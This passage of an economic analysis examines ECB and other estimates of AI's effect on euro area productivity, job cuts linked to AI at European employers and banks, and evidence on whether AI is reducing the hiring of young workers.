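The estimates rest on three assumptions:

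- **Exposure.** AI can affect 40% or 50% of GDP. In two further versions, the share rises over the ten years from 40% to 50%, or from 50% to 60%.
- **Adoption.** On the slow path, 40% of employees use AI after ten years. The fast path follows the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey, with 26% of workers after two years and 40% after three, then smaller increases each year.
- **Gain.** Productivity in the exposed tasks rises by 40%, which the staff took as an average of recent research.

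The survey found that 40% of workers already used AI in 2025, so by that measure the slow path was out of date before Lane described it. The rise to 52% in 2026 fits the fast path. But those shares include occasional users, who are unlikely to become 40% more productive in every exposed task. The slow path is still a plausible forecast of how long firms will take to build AI into their work.

The three assumptions alone do not produce the published result. On the slow path, multiplying 40% exposure by 40% adoption and a 40% gain gives 6.4% after ten years, about three times what 0.2 points a year would produce. The staff must have made a further reduction, which Lane did not explain. He cited a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that only about 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to hand over to AI within ten years. Applying that share to 6.4% gives 1.5%. If the ECB staff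 did something similar, their results depend heavily on that share, which Acemoglu took from research on image recognition, not chatbots or AI agents.

Reuters put the gains at 1.5 and 4 percentage points, and readers could easily take these for annual rates. Canepa (2026), in *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years*, wrote that AI could lift "productivity growth" by more than 4 percentage points over the next decade. Neither number appears in the text of Lane's speech, which gives only annual rates. They match the speech's chart of gains "over ten years", so they are almost certainly cumulative. The arithmetic supports this:

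- 0.2 points a year: 1.002¹⁰ = 1.020, a gain of 2.0% after ten years
- 0.3 points a year: 1.003¹⁰ = 1.030, a gain of 3.0%
- 0.4 points a year: 1.004¹⁰ = 1.041, a gain of 4.1%

A ten-year gain of 1.5% is just under 0.15% a year, so a total slightly above 1.5% would round to the 0.2 in the speech. If 1.5% and 4% were annual rates, productivity would be 16% and 48% higher after ten years. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Prepares for Digital Transformation, Anticipating Impact of AI* (2026) gave the annual range correctly. Canepa also described the higher estimate as a case in which at least half the economy adopted AI, but in the ECB's scenarios, half is the share of GDP that AI could affect.

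The 4% in this forecast is a possible gain for the whole euro area by about 2036. It is unrelated to the 4% productivity gain that the BIS and EIB study found inside firms, and to the 4-point hiring difference in SAFE.

Other forecasts that Lane and Lagarde cited vary far more than the ECB's own scenarios. The table converts each into a ten-year total.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year, points | Total after ten years |
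|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 | At most 0.66% |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | About 0.2 | About 2% |
| Bergaud, for the euro area | 0.29 | 2.9% |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | 0.3–0.4 | 3.0–4.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 7.0% |
| Lagarde, if AI resembles the US digital boom | 0.8 | 8.3% |
| Lagarde, if AI resembles electricity in the 1920s | 1.3 | 13.8% |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 | 16% |
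| McKinsey, including other automation | Up to 3.4 | Up to 40% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some forecasts are for total factor productivity and others for labour productivity. Labour productivity tends to rise more, since firms that become more efficient usually also invest more. If capital's share of income is one third, an extra 0.4 points of growth in total factor productivity would eventually add 0.4 ÷ ⅔, or 0.6 points, to growth in output per hour.

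Even after that adjustment, the ECB staff's fast scenario is below the lower of the two figures Lagarde gave in Bratislava. She presented those figures as comparisons with past technologies, not as forecasts, but her speech alone would have left an audience with a much more hopeful picture than Lane's would have.

If the staff are right, the official figures will not soon show whether AI is raising productivity. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about 0.5 percentage points from year to year, and that the trend without AI is known and stable. The margin of error on average growth over *n* years is then about 2 × 0.5 ÷ √*n* points. Economists would need a little over eight years of data to detect an extra 0.35 points a year, the middle of the fast range, and 25 years to detect the slow path's 0.2 points.

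## Job cuts that European employers have linked to AI

A wave of redundancies should be much easier to see than an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth. Large employers announce their cuts, unions protest, and laid-off workers who look for new jobs soon appear in the unemployment figures. The euro area totals showed no such wave when Lagarde spoke on 26 February 2026, and still none in early December. But employers have begun to mention AI when they cut jobs, and banks in particular may shrink a great deal through retirements and unfilled posts, with few redundancies.

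### Unemployment and employment since February

Eurostat published its February unemployment figure about five weeks after the hearing, so Lagarde could not have known it. Eunews (2026) reported a rate of 6.2%, or 10.919 million people. Eurostat soon raised the rate to 6.3%, as Trading Economics' *Euro Area Jobless Rate Falls to 6.2%* noted, and the March figures imply that about 11.05 million people were unemployed in February, roughly 128,000 more than first reported.

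Unemployment has risen since. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) reports 11.632 million unemployed people in October, 507,000 more than a year earlier and nearly 600,000 more than in February. Employment also grew, by 0.4% to 0.5% a year. Both can rise at once when more people start looking for work.

Unemployment has not risen most in the countries where AI has spread furthest. Italy had 207,000 more unemployed people in October 2026 than a year earlier, two fifths of the euro area's increase, while the Netherlands had 3,000 more. *Mind the Gap* found that Italy had the lowest share of workers using generative AI of the six European countries it covered, and that Dutch workers spent more of their working time using it than Italians did. Italian output per person also fell in the second quarter of 2026, but it should rise if firms produce the same amount with AI and fewer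 people. This comparison covers only two countries, but AI doesn't appear to have caused the Italian increase.

### How many redundancies would show in the totals

If 11.632 million people are 6.6% of the labour force, the euro area has about 176 million people working or looking for work. Each tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate therefore represents 176,000 people. The number of redundancies needed to produce such a rise depends on how long people take to find another job:

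extra unemployed = redundancies per month × average months out of work

If the average is six months, employers would have to make about 29,000 more people redundant than usual every month to raise the rate by 0.1 points. Even that would be easy to miss, since Eurostat revised the February total by almost as much, and unemployment rose by 113,000 between August and September 2026.

A rise of half a percentage point in the unemployment rate would be hard to overlook, because it is well above the past year's change of 0.3 points. It would mean 880,000 more unemployed people. If people took six months to find work, that would require about 147,000 extra redundancies a month for at least six months. If they took a year, it would require half as many a month, but for a full year.

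The totals are therefore good evidence that AI has not caused redundancies on the scale of a million or more a year, but they are almost no help in judging whether it has caused 50,000. They also record only the net result, so neither would change much if some employers dismissed several hundred thousand people and others quickly hired them.

### Eurofound's record of large restructurings

The unemployment figures do not show why people lost their jobs. The closest thing to a European count of AI-related cuts comes from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. Its European Restructuring Monitor collects announcements of large job cuts and large expansions, mostly of 100 jobs or more.

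For the July 2026 Eurofound report *IT sector in focus*, Hurley, Sostero and colleagues searched the descriptions of more than 32,000 restructurings for words such as "AI", "machine learning", "language model" and "big data". They found 164 cases, about 0.5% of the total. Until 2024 most of these were announcements of new jobs, and job cuts began to appear only in 2025. They also considered whether AI would set off another large wave of restructuring and found "little evidence that this is happening".

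The data on the IT sector run to January 2026, so this is close to the evidence available when Lagarde spoke, and it supports her claim. The 0.5% share is a poor guide to recent cases, though, because the records go back about two decades and most of the 32,000 restructurings took place before any employer could have replaced staff with a chatbot. The share among announcements from 2025 would be more useful.

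The search could overstate or understate the job losses caused by AI. According to a chart note in Eurofound's *Announced net employment effects of restructuring mentioning AI* (2026), the totals include every job lost or gained in a case that mentions AI, even if AI was only one factor. A telecoms company that cut 1,000 jobs after a merger and mentioned AI in passing would therefore add 1,000 to the losses. The totals would leave out a company that replaced 1,000 people with AI but called it "simplification".

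The same records show that technology companies can cut many jobs at once for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 2020 and mid-2022, these companies hired heavily because people were working and shopping from home. From November 2022, they cut large numbers of jobs as demand and advertising revenue weakened. Meta, Facebook's owner, announced 320 job losses in Ireland that month and another 490 in May 2023. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so generative AI can hardly have taken over the work of the 320 people in the first round.

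### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

Most of the prominent cases are at technology companies and banks. Hurley and colleagues describe cuts at three American companies with staff in Europe. For employers based in the euro area, The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* covers the Dutch bank ABN Amro, Euronews' *SAP weighs at least 10,000 job cuts amid AI shift, reports say* (2026) covers the German software company SAP, and wallstreetONLINE's *35 Prozent weniger Mitarbeiter?* (2026) ("35 per cent fewer employees?") covers Deutsche Bank.

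| Employer | Reduction | Timing | Link with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN Amro | About 20% of full-time staff | Announced November 2025, to be complete by 2028 | Mainly through automation | The Next Web |
| SAP | At least 10,000 jobs, under consideration | Press reports of November 2026 | Part of a shift towards AI | Euronews |
| Deutsche Bank | Tens of thousands of retirements | Coming years | Chief executive sees AI as key to coping with the losses | wallstreetONLINE |
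| Amazon, Spain | 1,200 proposed redundancies, 920 after talks | 2025 | Indirect: less bureaucracy and more resources for its top priorities | Hurley and colleagues |
| Microsoft, France and Ireland | About 440 layoffs | 2025 | Indirect: the company was spending heavily on AI | Hurley and colleagues |
| Salesforce, worldwide | 5,000 jobs | February and September 2025 | AI takes over work that staff used to do | Hurley and colleagues |

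Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made the clearest claim that AI had replaced people. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company was becoming an "agentic enterprise", one that uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for work that human agents had done, and moves money into sales and faster-growing areas. The 5,000 jobs are a worldwide total, so only some of them can have been in the euro area.

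Amazon and Microsoft linked their cuts to AI much more loosely. Amazon wanted to streamline the company and put its resources into its highest priorities. Microsoft's French employees were angry because the company was also promoting $80 billion of additional AI-related investment. Neither case shows that software now does the work of the people who left.

SAP's reported plan could be the largest of these cuts, but SAP has not announced it. If SAP dismissed 10,000 people at once, all of them in the euro area, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. The half-point rise described above would require about fifteen cuts of that size every month.

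Deutsche Bank's reductions, unlike the others, start with retirements rather than AI. The bank expects to lose tens of thousands of people this way, and its chief executive, Christian Sewing, hopes AI will help it manage without them. If he is right, the bank could become much smaller with few redundancies.

### The forecast for European bank jobs

Banks employ many people to process documents, check customers' identities and monitor risk, and AI can do parts of this work. In January 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that European banks would cut about 10% of their jobs by 2030. According to Techzine's *AI threatens 200,000 jobs at European banks by 2030*, the forecast covered 35 banks with 2.12 million employees, and Morgan Stanley attributed the losses to branch closures as well as AI.

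In May Morgan Stanley doubled the forecast to as much as 20%, or roughly 400,000 jobs. The Next Web reported that more banks had committed to AI-led restructuring and that productivity gains seemed to be arriving faster than the analysts had expected. It also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that such gains lead to job cuts across the industry at the rate assumed in the new forecast.

Europe here includes countries outside the euro area. Some of the largest announced cuts are at British and Swiss banks, including around 20,000 jobs at HSBC and, according to Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026), 5,000 at Barclays. Even if all 400,000 jobs were in the euro area and all ended in redundancies, spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2030, about 7,300 people would be made redundant each month. If they were out of work for six months on average, that would add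 44,000 people to the unemployed and 0.02 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Morgan Stanley does not expect most of the cuts to be redundancies. It assumes that banks will shrink mainly through early retirement, agreed departures and not replacing people who leave. That is arithmetically possible. A bank that loses 5% of its staff each year to retirement and resignation (an assumed rate) and replaces nobody has this share of its workforce left after five years:

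0.95⁵ = 0.774, a reduction of 22.6%

The forecast could come true in full, and one in five European bank jobs could disappear, without the "waves of redundancies" that Lagarde mentioned. In practice, banks would still hire some people, especially data engineers and specialists who check AI systems, so some more people would have to leave other jobs.

European banks were also cutting jobs quickly before generative AI existed. Fortune (2019) reported that more than 50 banks worldwide had announced 77,780 cuts that year, almost 82% of them in Europe, or about 64,000 jobs. Negative interest rates were reducing European banks' profits at the time. Morgan Stanley's January forecast amounts to around 40,000 cuts a year over five years, and its May forecast to around 80,000. The comparison is loose because the lists of banks differ and banks carry out announced cuts over several years. Still, the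 lower forecast implies cuts no faster than those European banks were already making without AI, and some of the jobs in the higher forecast would probably have disappeared anyway.

### Why an employer's explanation is weak evidence

An employer may have good reason to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because adopting AI sounds better to shareholders than overhiring or weak sales. Hurley and colleagues could not tell whether AI had caused the cuts in their 2025 cases or whether companies had blamed it to hide financial trouble or bad management.

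Most large cuts in Europe have several possible causes. In November 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Korumacı tarifeler, Çin rekabeti ve yapay zeka Avrupa'da işten çıkarma dalgasını derinleştiriyor* ("Protectionist tariffs, Chinese competition and AI are deepening the wave of layoffs in Europe") covered cuts at companies including Volkswagen, Bosch, Allianz Partners and Vodafone. It attributed the cuts to American tariffs, competition from China, high borrowing costs, the war in Ukraine and weak demand at home, as well as AI. A report of a "wave of layoffs" nine months after Lagarde's remark therefore need not contradict her, since she was speaking of a wave caused by AI.

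A company that spends heavily on data centres and software may also cut jobs to pay for them, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks American layoffs, argued in April that money for jobs was going to AI even where AI was not replacing the workers. Microsoft's employees in France suspected something similar. Such cuts are a consequence of AI, but they are not evidence that it has made anyone more productive.

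Other employers use AI to reduce staff without saying so. Fortune noted in 2019 that many banks eliminated jobs without disclosing their plans, and an employer about to negotiate with a union has little reason to announce that software will take over its members' work. But the lack of an explanation does not prove that AI was involved. The Brussels Times' *Dutch ING bank to cut 400 jobs, despite rise in profits* (2026) gave no reason for the cut, and AI is only one possible reason for a profitable bank to shrink its corporate division.

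The ECB's survey of firms avoids part of this problem because managers answer in confidence and so have no reason to tailor their answers to investors. It is therefore better evidence than press releases, and it found that the minority of AI users that wanted to lower labour costs were more likely than others to lay people off.

### How European rules delay cuts and change their form

The EU's 1998 directive on collective redundancies requires employers considering dismissals above a certain number to consult workers' representatives first. Each country can choose between two thresholds. The first is at least 20 redundancies within 90 days. The second covers 30 days and depends on the size of the workplace, with a threshold of 30 redundancies for workplaces of 300 people or more.

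The employer must consult in good time, with the aim of reaching an agreement, on ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that notification. National laws add further requirements. In Germany, works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them) can negotiate a "social plan" that sets severance pay, and the minimum notice period rises with length of service to seven months after 20 years.

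An invented example shows how long this can take. In January 2026 a German insurer decides that AI can do the work of 500 of its employees:

1. The insurer negotiates with its works council until July.
2. By August, 300 of the 500 have accepted severance pay or early retirement.
3. The insurer notifies the authorities about the other 200 and gives them notice in September.
4. Those with the longest service leave at the end of April 2027.

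The insurer had already made its decision when Lagarde spoke, but nobody had left and perhaps nobody outside the company knew. Fifteen months after the decision, it has made 200 people redundant rather than 500. People who took early retirement and are not looking for work will not appear in the unemployment figures, because Eurostat counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks.

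The rules also give employers a reason to prefer voluntary departures. In Germany, an employer choosing whom to dismiss must consider age, length of service, family obligations and severe disability, so it may have to keep the people it most wants to dismiss. If it instead offers severance pay to employees who agree to leave, it can avoid some disputes and shorten the process. Consultation can also save jobs. After talks with employee representatives, Amazon reduced its planned redundancies in Spain by 280, or 23%.

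For these reasons, a low number of redundancies in early 2026 is weak evidence of how many redundancies employers had planned. However, European law probably did not hide a large number of planned dismissals. Employers must start consulting while they are still considering the cuts, so large plans usually become public well before anyone leaves. If hundreds of European companies had been preparing mass dismissals because of AI in 2025, many should have appeared among Eurofound's announcements by January 2026, unless they concealed the reason. Plans to leave posts empty are much easier to miss, because the directive does not require employers to consult anyone when they stop hiring.

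### The American count

American employers can generally dismiss people faster, so a wave of AI layoffs might appear there first. Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The American labour force is about 173 million on Eurostat's figures, nearly the same size as the euro area's, so the two can be compared directly. If 5,000 people a month lost their jobs to AI and each spent six months out of work, about 30,000 more people would be unemployed at any time. That would add 0.02 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which is far too little to notice.

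Goldman counted only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. Its economists separately estimated, as of June, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month. That is more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs, which suggests that much of AI's effect on American jobs came through posts that employers did not fill or cuts they did not attribute to AI. The two figures cover different periods, so the ratio is approximate.

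The monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May 2026, a record and about 40% of all the cuts announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265, the lowest number of the year. That 97% drop is too large and too quick to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace people, so the count measures what companies say at least as much as what AI does. A few big companies may have announced their cuts in May, or companies may have later found other explanations more convenient. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers gave most often in 2026.

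Comparing industries avoids relying on what companies say. Goldman found a statistically significant link between greater AI use and weaker employment growth in American industries outside manufacturing. It saw the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In Europe, Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries. The difference could reflect lower use of AI in Europe, stronger protection against dismissal or a different method.

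Goldman's economists have not ruled out a wave of AI layoffs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns, when they are cutting costs anyway. In November Goldman expected America's "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). European employers have even more reason to wait, because dismissals take them longer and cost more, and retirements each year reduce the number of dismissals they need. The euro area economy grew by 1.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so employers there have not yet faced a recession, when Briggs's pattern would appear.

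## Whether AI is reducing the hiring of young workers

When employers leave posts empty, many of the applicants who lose out are young, so an early effect of AI on jobs should appear among young workers. Young people's employment in technology businesses has fallen steeply since 2023 across the euro area, including in France and Ireland. But researchers who followed individual workers in Finland and Denmark found no sign that AI was the cause.

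### How employment can fall with no redundancies

A hypothetical consultancy recruits ten 22-year-old graduates every year and keeps them all, so it employs 40 people aged 22 to 25. AI then takes over some of the beginners' work, and the firm starts recruiting eight a year. Ten people still turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks by two a year for four years and settles at 32, a fifth smaller, without anyone losing a job.

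Lagarde's statement about redundancies would be true of this firm. But if many firms behaved this way, her broader remark that the ECB was "not yet seeing consequences in terms of the labour market" would be false.

Unemployment figures can miss part of the effect, because people who can't find a first job may study for longer or stop looking. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) of the ECB report that the share of 15- to 24-year-olds who were working or looking for work fell by 0.8 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2026. The share for the whole population rose by about as much.

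### How researchers compare exposed and less exposed jobs

Few countries record which workers use AI, so most studies rely on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) describes two common scores. In the one by Eloundou and co-authors, a task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a job consists of ten equal tasks, and a chatbot could speed up four of them this much alone and two with extra software, the job's score is 0.5.

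The other score comes from the AI company Anthropic, which sorted millions of conversations with its model Claude by the task users wanted help with. It also separates automation, where the model does the task, from cases where the model works alongside the user.

Researchers then rank occupations by score, usually in five groups, and compare how employment has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

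gap = (1 + growth in exposed jobs) ÷ (1 + growth in less exposed jobs) − 1

AI is a plausible explanation if the gap is large for people in their early twenties and absent for people in their forties, because beginners do more of the routine written work that language models handle well.

A stricter version compares jobs within the same firm. For firm *f*, exposure group *q* and month *t*:

log(expected employment) = γ(*q,t*) + α(*f,q*) + β(*f,t*)

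The fixed effect β accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a hiring freeze, and α accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. γ then shows whether exposed jobs grew more or less than the least exposed jobs in the same firms. Researchers estimate the equation separately for each age group.

### What else could produce the same gap

ChatGPT was released during a sharp rise in interest rates. Software companies that had relied on cheap borrowing would have hired less in 2023 even without AI, and many had also overhired during the pandemic. The jobs they hire for rank high on every measure of exposure to AI.

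The choice of starting date alone can create a gap between more and less exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, point out that during the pandemic, young Americans in less exposed occupations lost far more jobs than those in exposed ones. If a study starts before those jobs came back, the rehiring of waiters and shop assistants looks like a decline in programming jobs. They excluded the affected periods and still found a decline among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, which was largest in the periods ending in 2026.

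Remote work is another possible explanation. In a May 2026 paper cited by Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, Lambert and Schindler attribute weak hiring of beginners to the rise of working from home, perhaps because it makes new staff harder to train. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

Exposure to AI also differs from use of it, and different exposure scores give different results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a review for the French Treasury, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) describe an American test of five scores. Under two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points relative to other workers. The other three showed no significant rise.

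### The Stanford payroll study

The debate about young workers began in August 2025 with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by three Stanford University economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. By November, using data to September, they put the decline at 16%.

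The revised version of August 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

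The 13% and 16% figures compare jobs within firms, while the 19% figure is the simple gap, so the three should not be read as a single trend. The simple gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

The researchers found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, and experienced workers showed no gap comparable to the one for young workers. Most of the adjustment came from reduced hiring, as in the invented consultancy, and little came from changes in base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

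The best argument that AI is responsible is that there is no gap among experienced workers, whereas a slump in programming should hurt programmers of every age. This isn't conclusive, because a hiring freeze for any reason hurts beginners most, while people who already have jobs keep them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in the consultancy a single cut in recruitment made the young group shrink for four years, even though hiring did not fall again. The widening up to June 2026 suggests that hiring had not recovered, but it could have happened without a further fall in hiring.

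Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to the details of the method. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates.

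### The ECB's analysis of American jobs

ECB staff studied the United States because they expected the effects to appear there first. *AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026), a short article in the ECB's June 2026 Economic Bulletin, sorts American occupations into three groups by the risk that AI will replace people. The risk index starts from an occupation's exposure to AI and is adjusted down if AI mostly helps the people doing the job. For instance, programmers and computer science teachers are equally exposed, but the teachers' risk is lower.

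Between 2019 and 2025, average employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and rose by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. The difference is about 17 percentage points, which Pommer estimated at about 15 after allowing for changes in each industry, so the decline of particular industries explains little of the gap. Median hourly wages grew at about the same rate in both groups.

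The analysis does not separate workers by age, so it cannot show whether young workers were affected differently. It also covers three years before ChatGPT's release, including the pandemic. Pommer found that the gap grew faster after the release and attributed it to AI, including older tools such as automated translation. But the ECB article acknowledges that the method does not control for whether anyone adopted AI. An occupation could score high because its work is done on a screen, and screen work changed in several ways after 2019.

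The result concerns the mix of jobs, and the article calls the effect on total employment inconclusive. It cites Anthropic research that found no significant rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, which could mean that people moved to other occupations.

### Young workers in the euro area after allowing for growth

Chaloupka and Dias da Silva's August 2026 article is the ECB's closest study of the same problem in the euro area. Youth unemployment there was 15.1% in the first quarter of 2026, or 2.4 times the overall rate, up from 2.1 times three years earlier. Unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 barely changed over the same period, rising from 8.9% to 9.0%.

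To find out whether a weak economy could explain this, the authors used a version of Okun's law, the regular link between output and jobs:

employment growth = *a* + *b* × GDP growth + *c* × GDP growth last quarter + *d* × employment growth last quarter + residual

Chaloupka and Dias da Silva estimated the equation on data from 2008 to early 2026. A negative residual means that employment grew less than it usually does when the economy grows at that rate. For young workers, the residual was strongly positive in 2022 and 2023 and has been slightly negative since late 2024. They see the recent negative residual as broadly normal after a period of unusually strong hiring.

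The main exception was the ICT sector, where the number of workers aged 15 to 24 fell by 18.6% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, compared with 5.3% in professional services and 3.1% in finance. The fall in ICT was also much larger than the sector's growth would predict. AI could explain this gap if it let technology firms produce more with fewer beginners, but so could firms cutting back after earlier over-hiring. The authors concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to AI or to remote work.

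### Technology jobs in France and Ireland

France's statistical office, Insee, published *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) ("With the rise of generative AI, digital investment does more to drive growth") on 24 March, a month after the hearing. It examines employees aged 15 to 29, excluding apprentices, in the industries Insee considered most exposed to AI.

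| Industry in France | Young employees, change in the year to Q4 2025 | All employees, change from Q4 2023 to Q4 2025 | Part of that change due to the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and information services | −7.4% | −3.0% | −3.8 points |
| Publishing | −5.8% | −1.8% | −1.7 points |
| Head offices and management consulting | −3.7% | Slight rise | −1.0 point |

In IT services, young workers account for more than the whole decline, because employment of people aged 30 to 54 grew and added 1.4 points. The industry's output kept growing at about the same pace, so output per employee rose sharply. If AI is the reason, French IT services have seen both the productivity gain that Lagarde described and the harm to employment that she said was not yet visible.

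Insee said it could not attribute the fall directly to generative AI, since French employment was slowing generally and these industries could be in a downturn of their own. But it added that the industries' activity had held up and their workforce had grown steadily for 20 years, which makes the reversal abrupt. Insee compared industries rather than occupations, so the drop in young workers in IT services could include receptionists as well as programmers.

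The Irish Department of Finance (2026) published similar findings on 18 February 2026, before Lagarde spoke. It reported emerging evidence that AI might be influencing employment, particularly among younger workers and in highly digitised sectors. According to a Reuters report carried by the American broadcaster WKZO, the number of 15 to 29-year-olds working in technology firms fell by 20% between 2023 and 2025, while the number aged 30 to 59 grew by 12%. In less exposed sectors, employment grew faster among young workers than among older ones, so a general slump in youth employment cannot explain the fall.

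Newer figures, from *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026), are worse. Between the four quarters to March 2024 and the four quarters to March 2026, employment of 15 to 29-year-olds fell by 4.3% in high-risk sectors and rose by 5.2% in low-risk ones. By the Stanford formula, that is a gap of 9% (1 − 0.957 ÷ 1.052), about half the American figure. The two gaps are only loosely comparable, because the Irish figures are for a wider age group and a shorter period, and are grouped by sector instead of occupation.

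AI's effect on hiring is hard to isolate in Ireland, however. Large American technology companies employ many people there, and a few that stopped recruiting graduates after the pandemic boom could account for much of the fall. Hrynczuk called the results early signals rather than final conclusions.

Young people may also be turning away from technology careers. First-choice applications for ICT degrees in Ireland dropped from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, although applications overall rose. Most of those applicants have not yet graduated, so the drop cannot explain the present fall, but it could prolong it. In Switzerland, Goller and co-authors found that after ChatGPT's launch, young people searched much less for apprenticeships in occupations that demand cognitive and language skills. A later shortage of beginners in these jobs could be mistaken for weak demand from employers.

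### Register studies in the Nordic countries

The closest European replication of the Stanford study found nothing similar. Kauhanen and Rouvinen, writing for the Finnish economic research institute Etla, used the national incomes register, which contains essentially every wage payment in Finland. Their main data cover about 1.29 million private-sector employees a month, up to September 2025.

Employment of Finns aged 26 to 30 fell slightly after 2022, but by about as much in the occupations least exposed to AI as in the most exposed. Among those aged 22 to 25, it moved up and down with the seasons, with no lasting difference between more and less exposed occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen found the same result when they used Anthropic's score and separated automation from assistance. Within firms, young people's employment had, if anything, grown more in exposed jobs. This within-firm comparison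 covers only fairly large employers, because a firm needed at least ten employees in the age group every month to be included.

An earlier Finnish study, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, covered wage earners of all ages for two years after ChatGPT's release. It also found no significant difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations.

Danish research comes closest to measuring the use of AI rather than exposure to it. *AI and jobs*, a review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes how Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to administrative registers. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as in the Stanford study, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the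 decline, and the effect on beginners' earnings and hours was very close to zero over the first two years.

An exposure study of Denmark would therefore have reported a decline that AI use does not explain. This is a serious reason for caution about the French and Irish figures, which contain no information on use. But AI could still be reducing hiring, because a manager may stop recruiting in anticipation of AI before anyone at the firm uses it. The Danish results also end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

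Findings differ between Norway and Sweden, neighbouring countries outside the euro area. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers used three methods to compare 22 to 25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI in Norway. They found no evidence that AI had made young workers especially vulnerable, according to their university, NTNU. In Sweden, a register study found a significant fall in young people's employment in software development and customer service, and Magnus Lodefalk of Örebro University said that generative AI appeared to be partly responsible. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that the Swedish researchers attributed the overall drop in the country's job adverts mainly to the weak economy.

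### Vacancies and beginners' tasks in Germany

German evidence is more about vacancies than young workers. The Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH) found that vacancies had fallen more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations, where AI is most relevant, than in other occupations. IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence and the labour market") also reports that more people, especially the highly qualified, were looking for work as software developers in 2025 than in 2023. The institute could not tell whether the cause was AI, other structural changes or the weak German economy.

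Chopard and colleagues report that the OECD compared vacancy trends across countries and found no marked difference between industries more and less exposed to AI, except in the United States. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a German study by Storm and co-authors that found no meaningful displacement on average, but a higher risk for workers without deep expertise, a group that often includes beginners.

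Employers' plans give more reason for concern. In an ifo survey that a Bundestag paper cites, 14% of German firms already used AI for tasks that beginners typically do, and another 40% expected AI to take over such tasks within three years. These firms won't necessarily hire fewer beginners, since they can give them other work, but the answers suggest that studies with data ending in 2024 or 2025 may have been too early to detect any effect on hiring.

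### Whether Europe matches America

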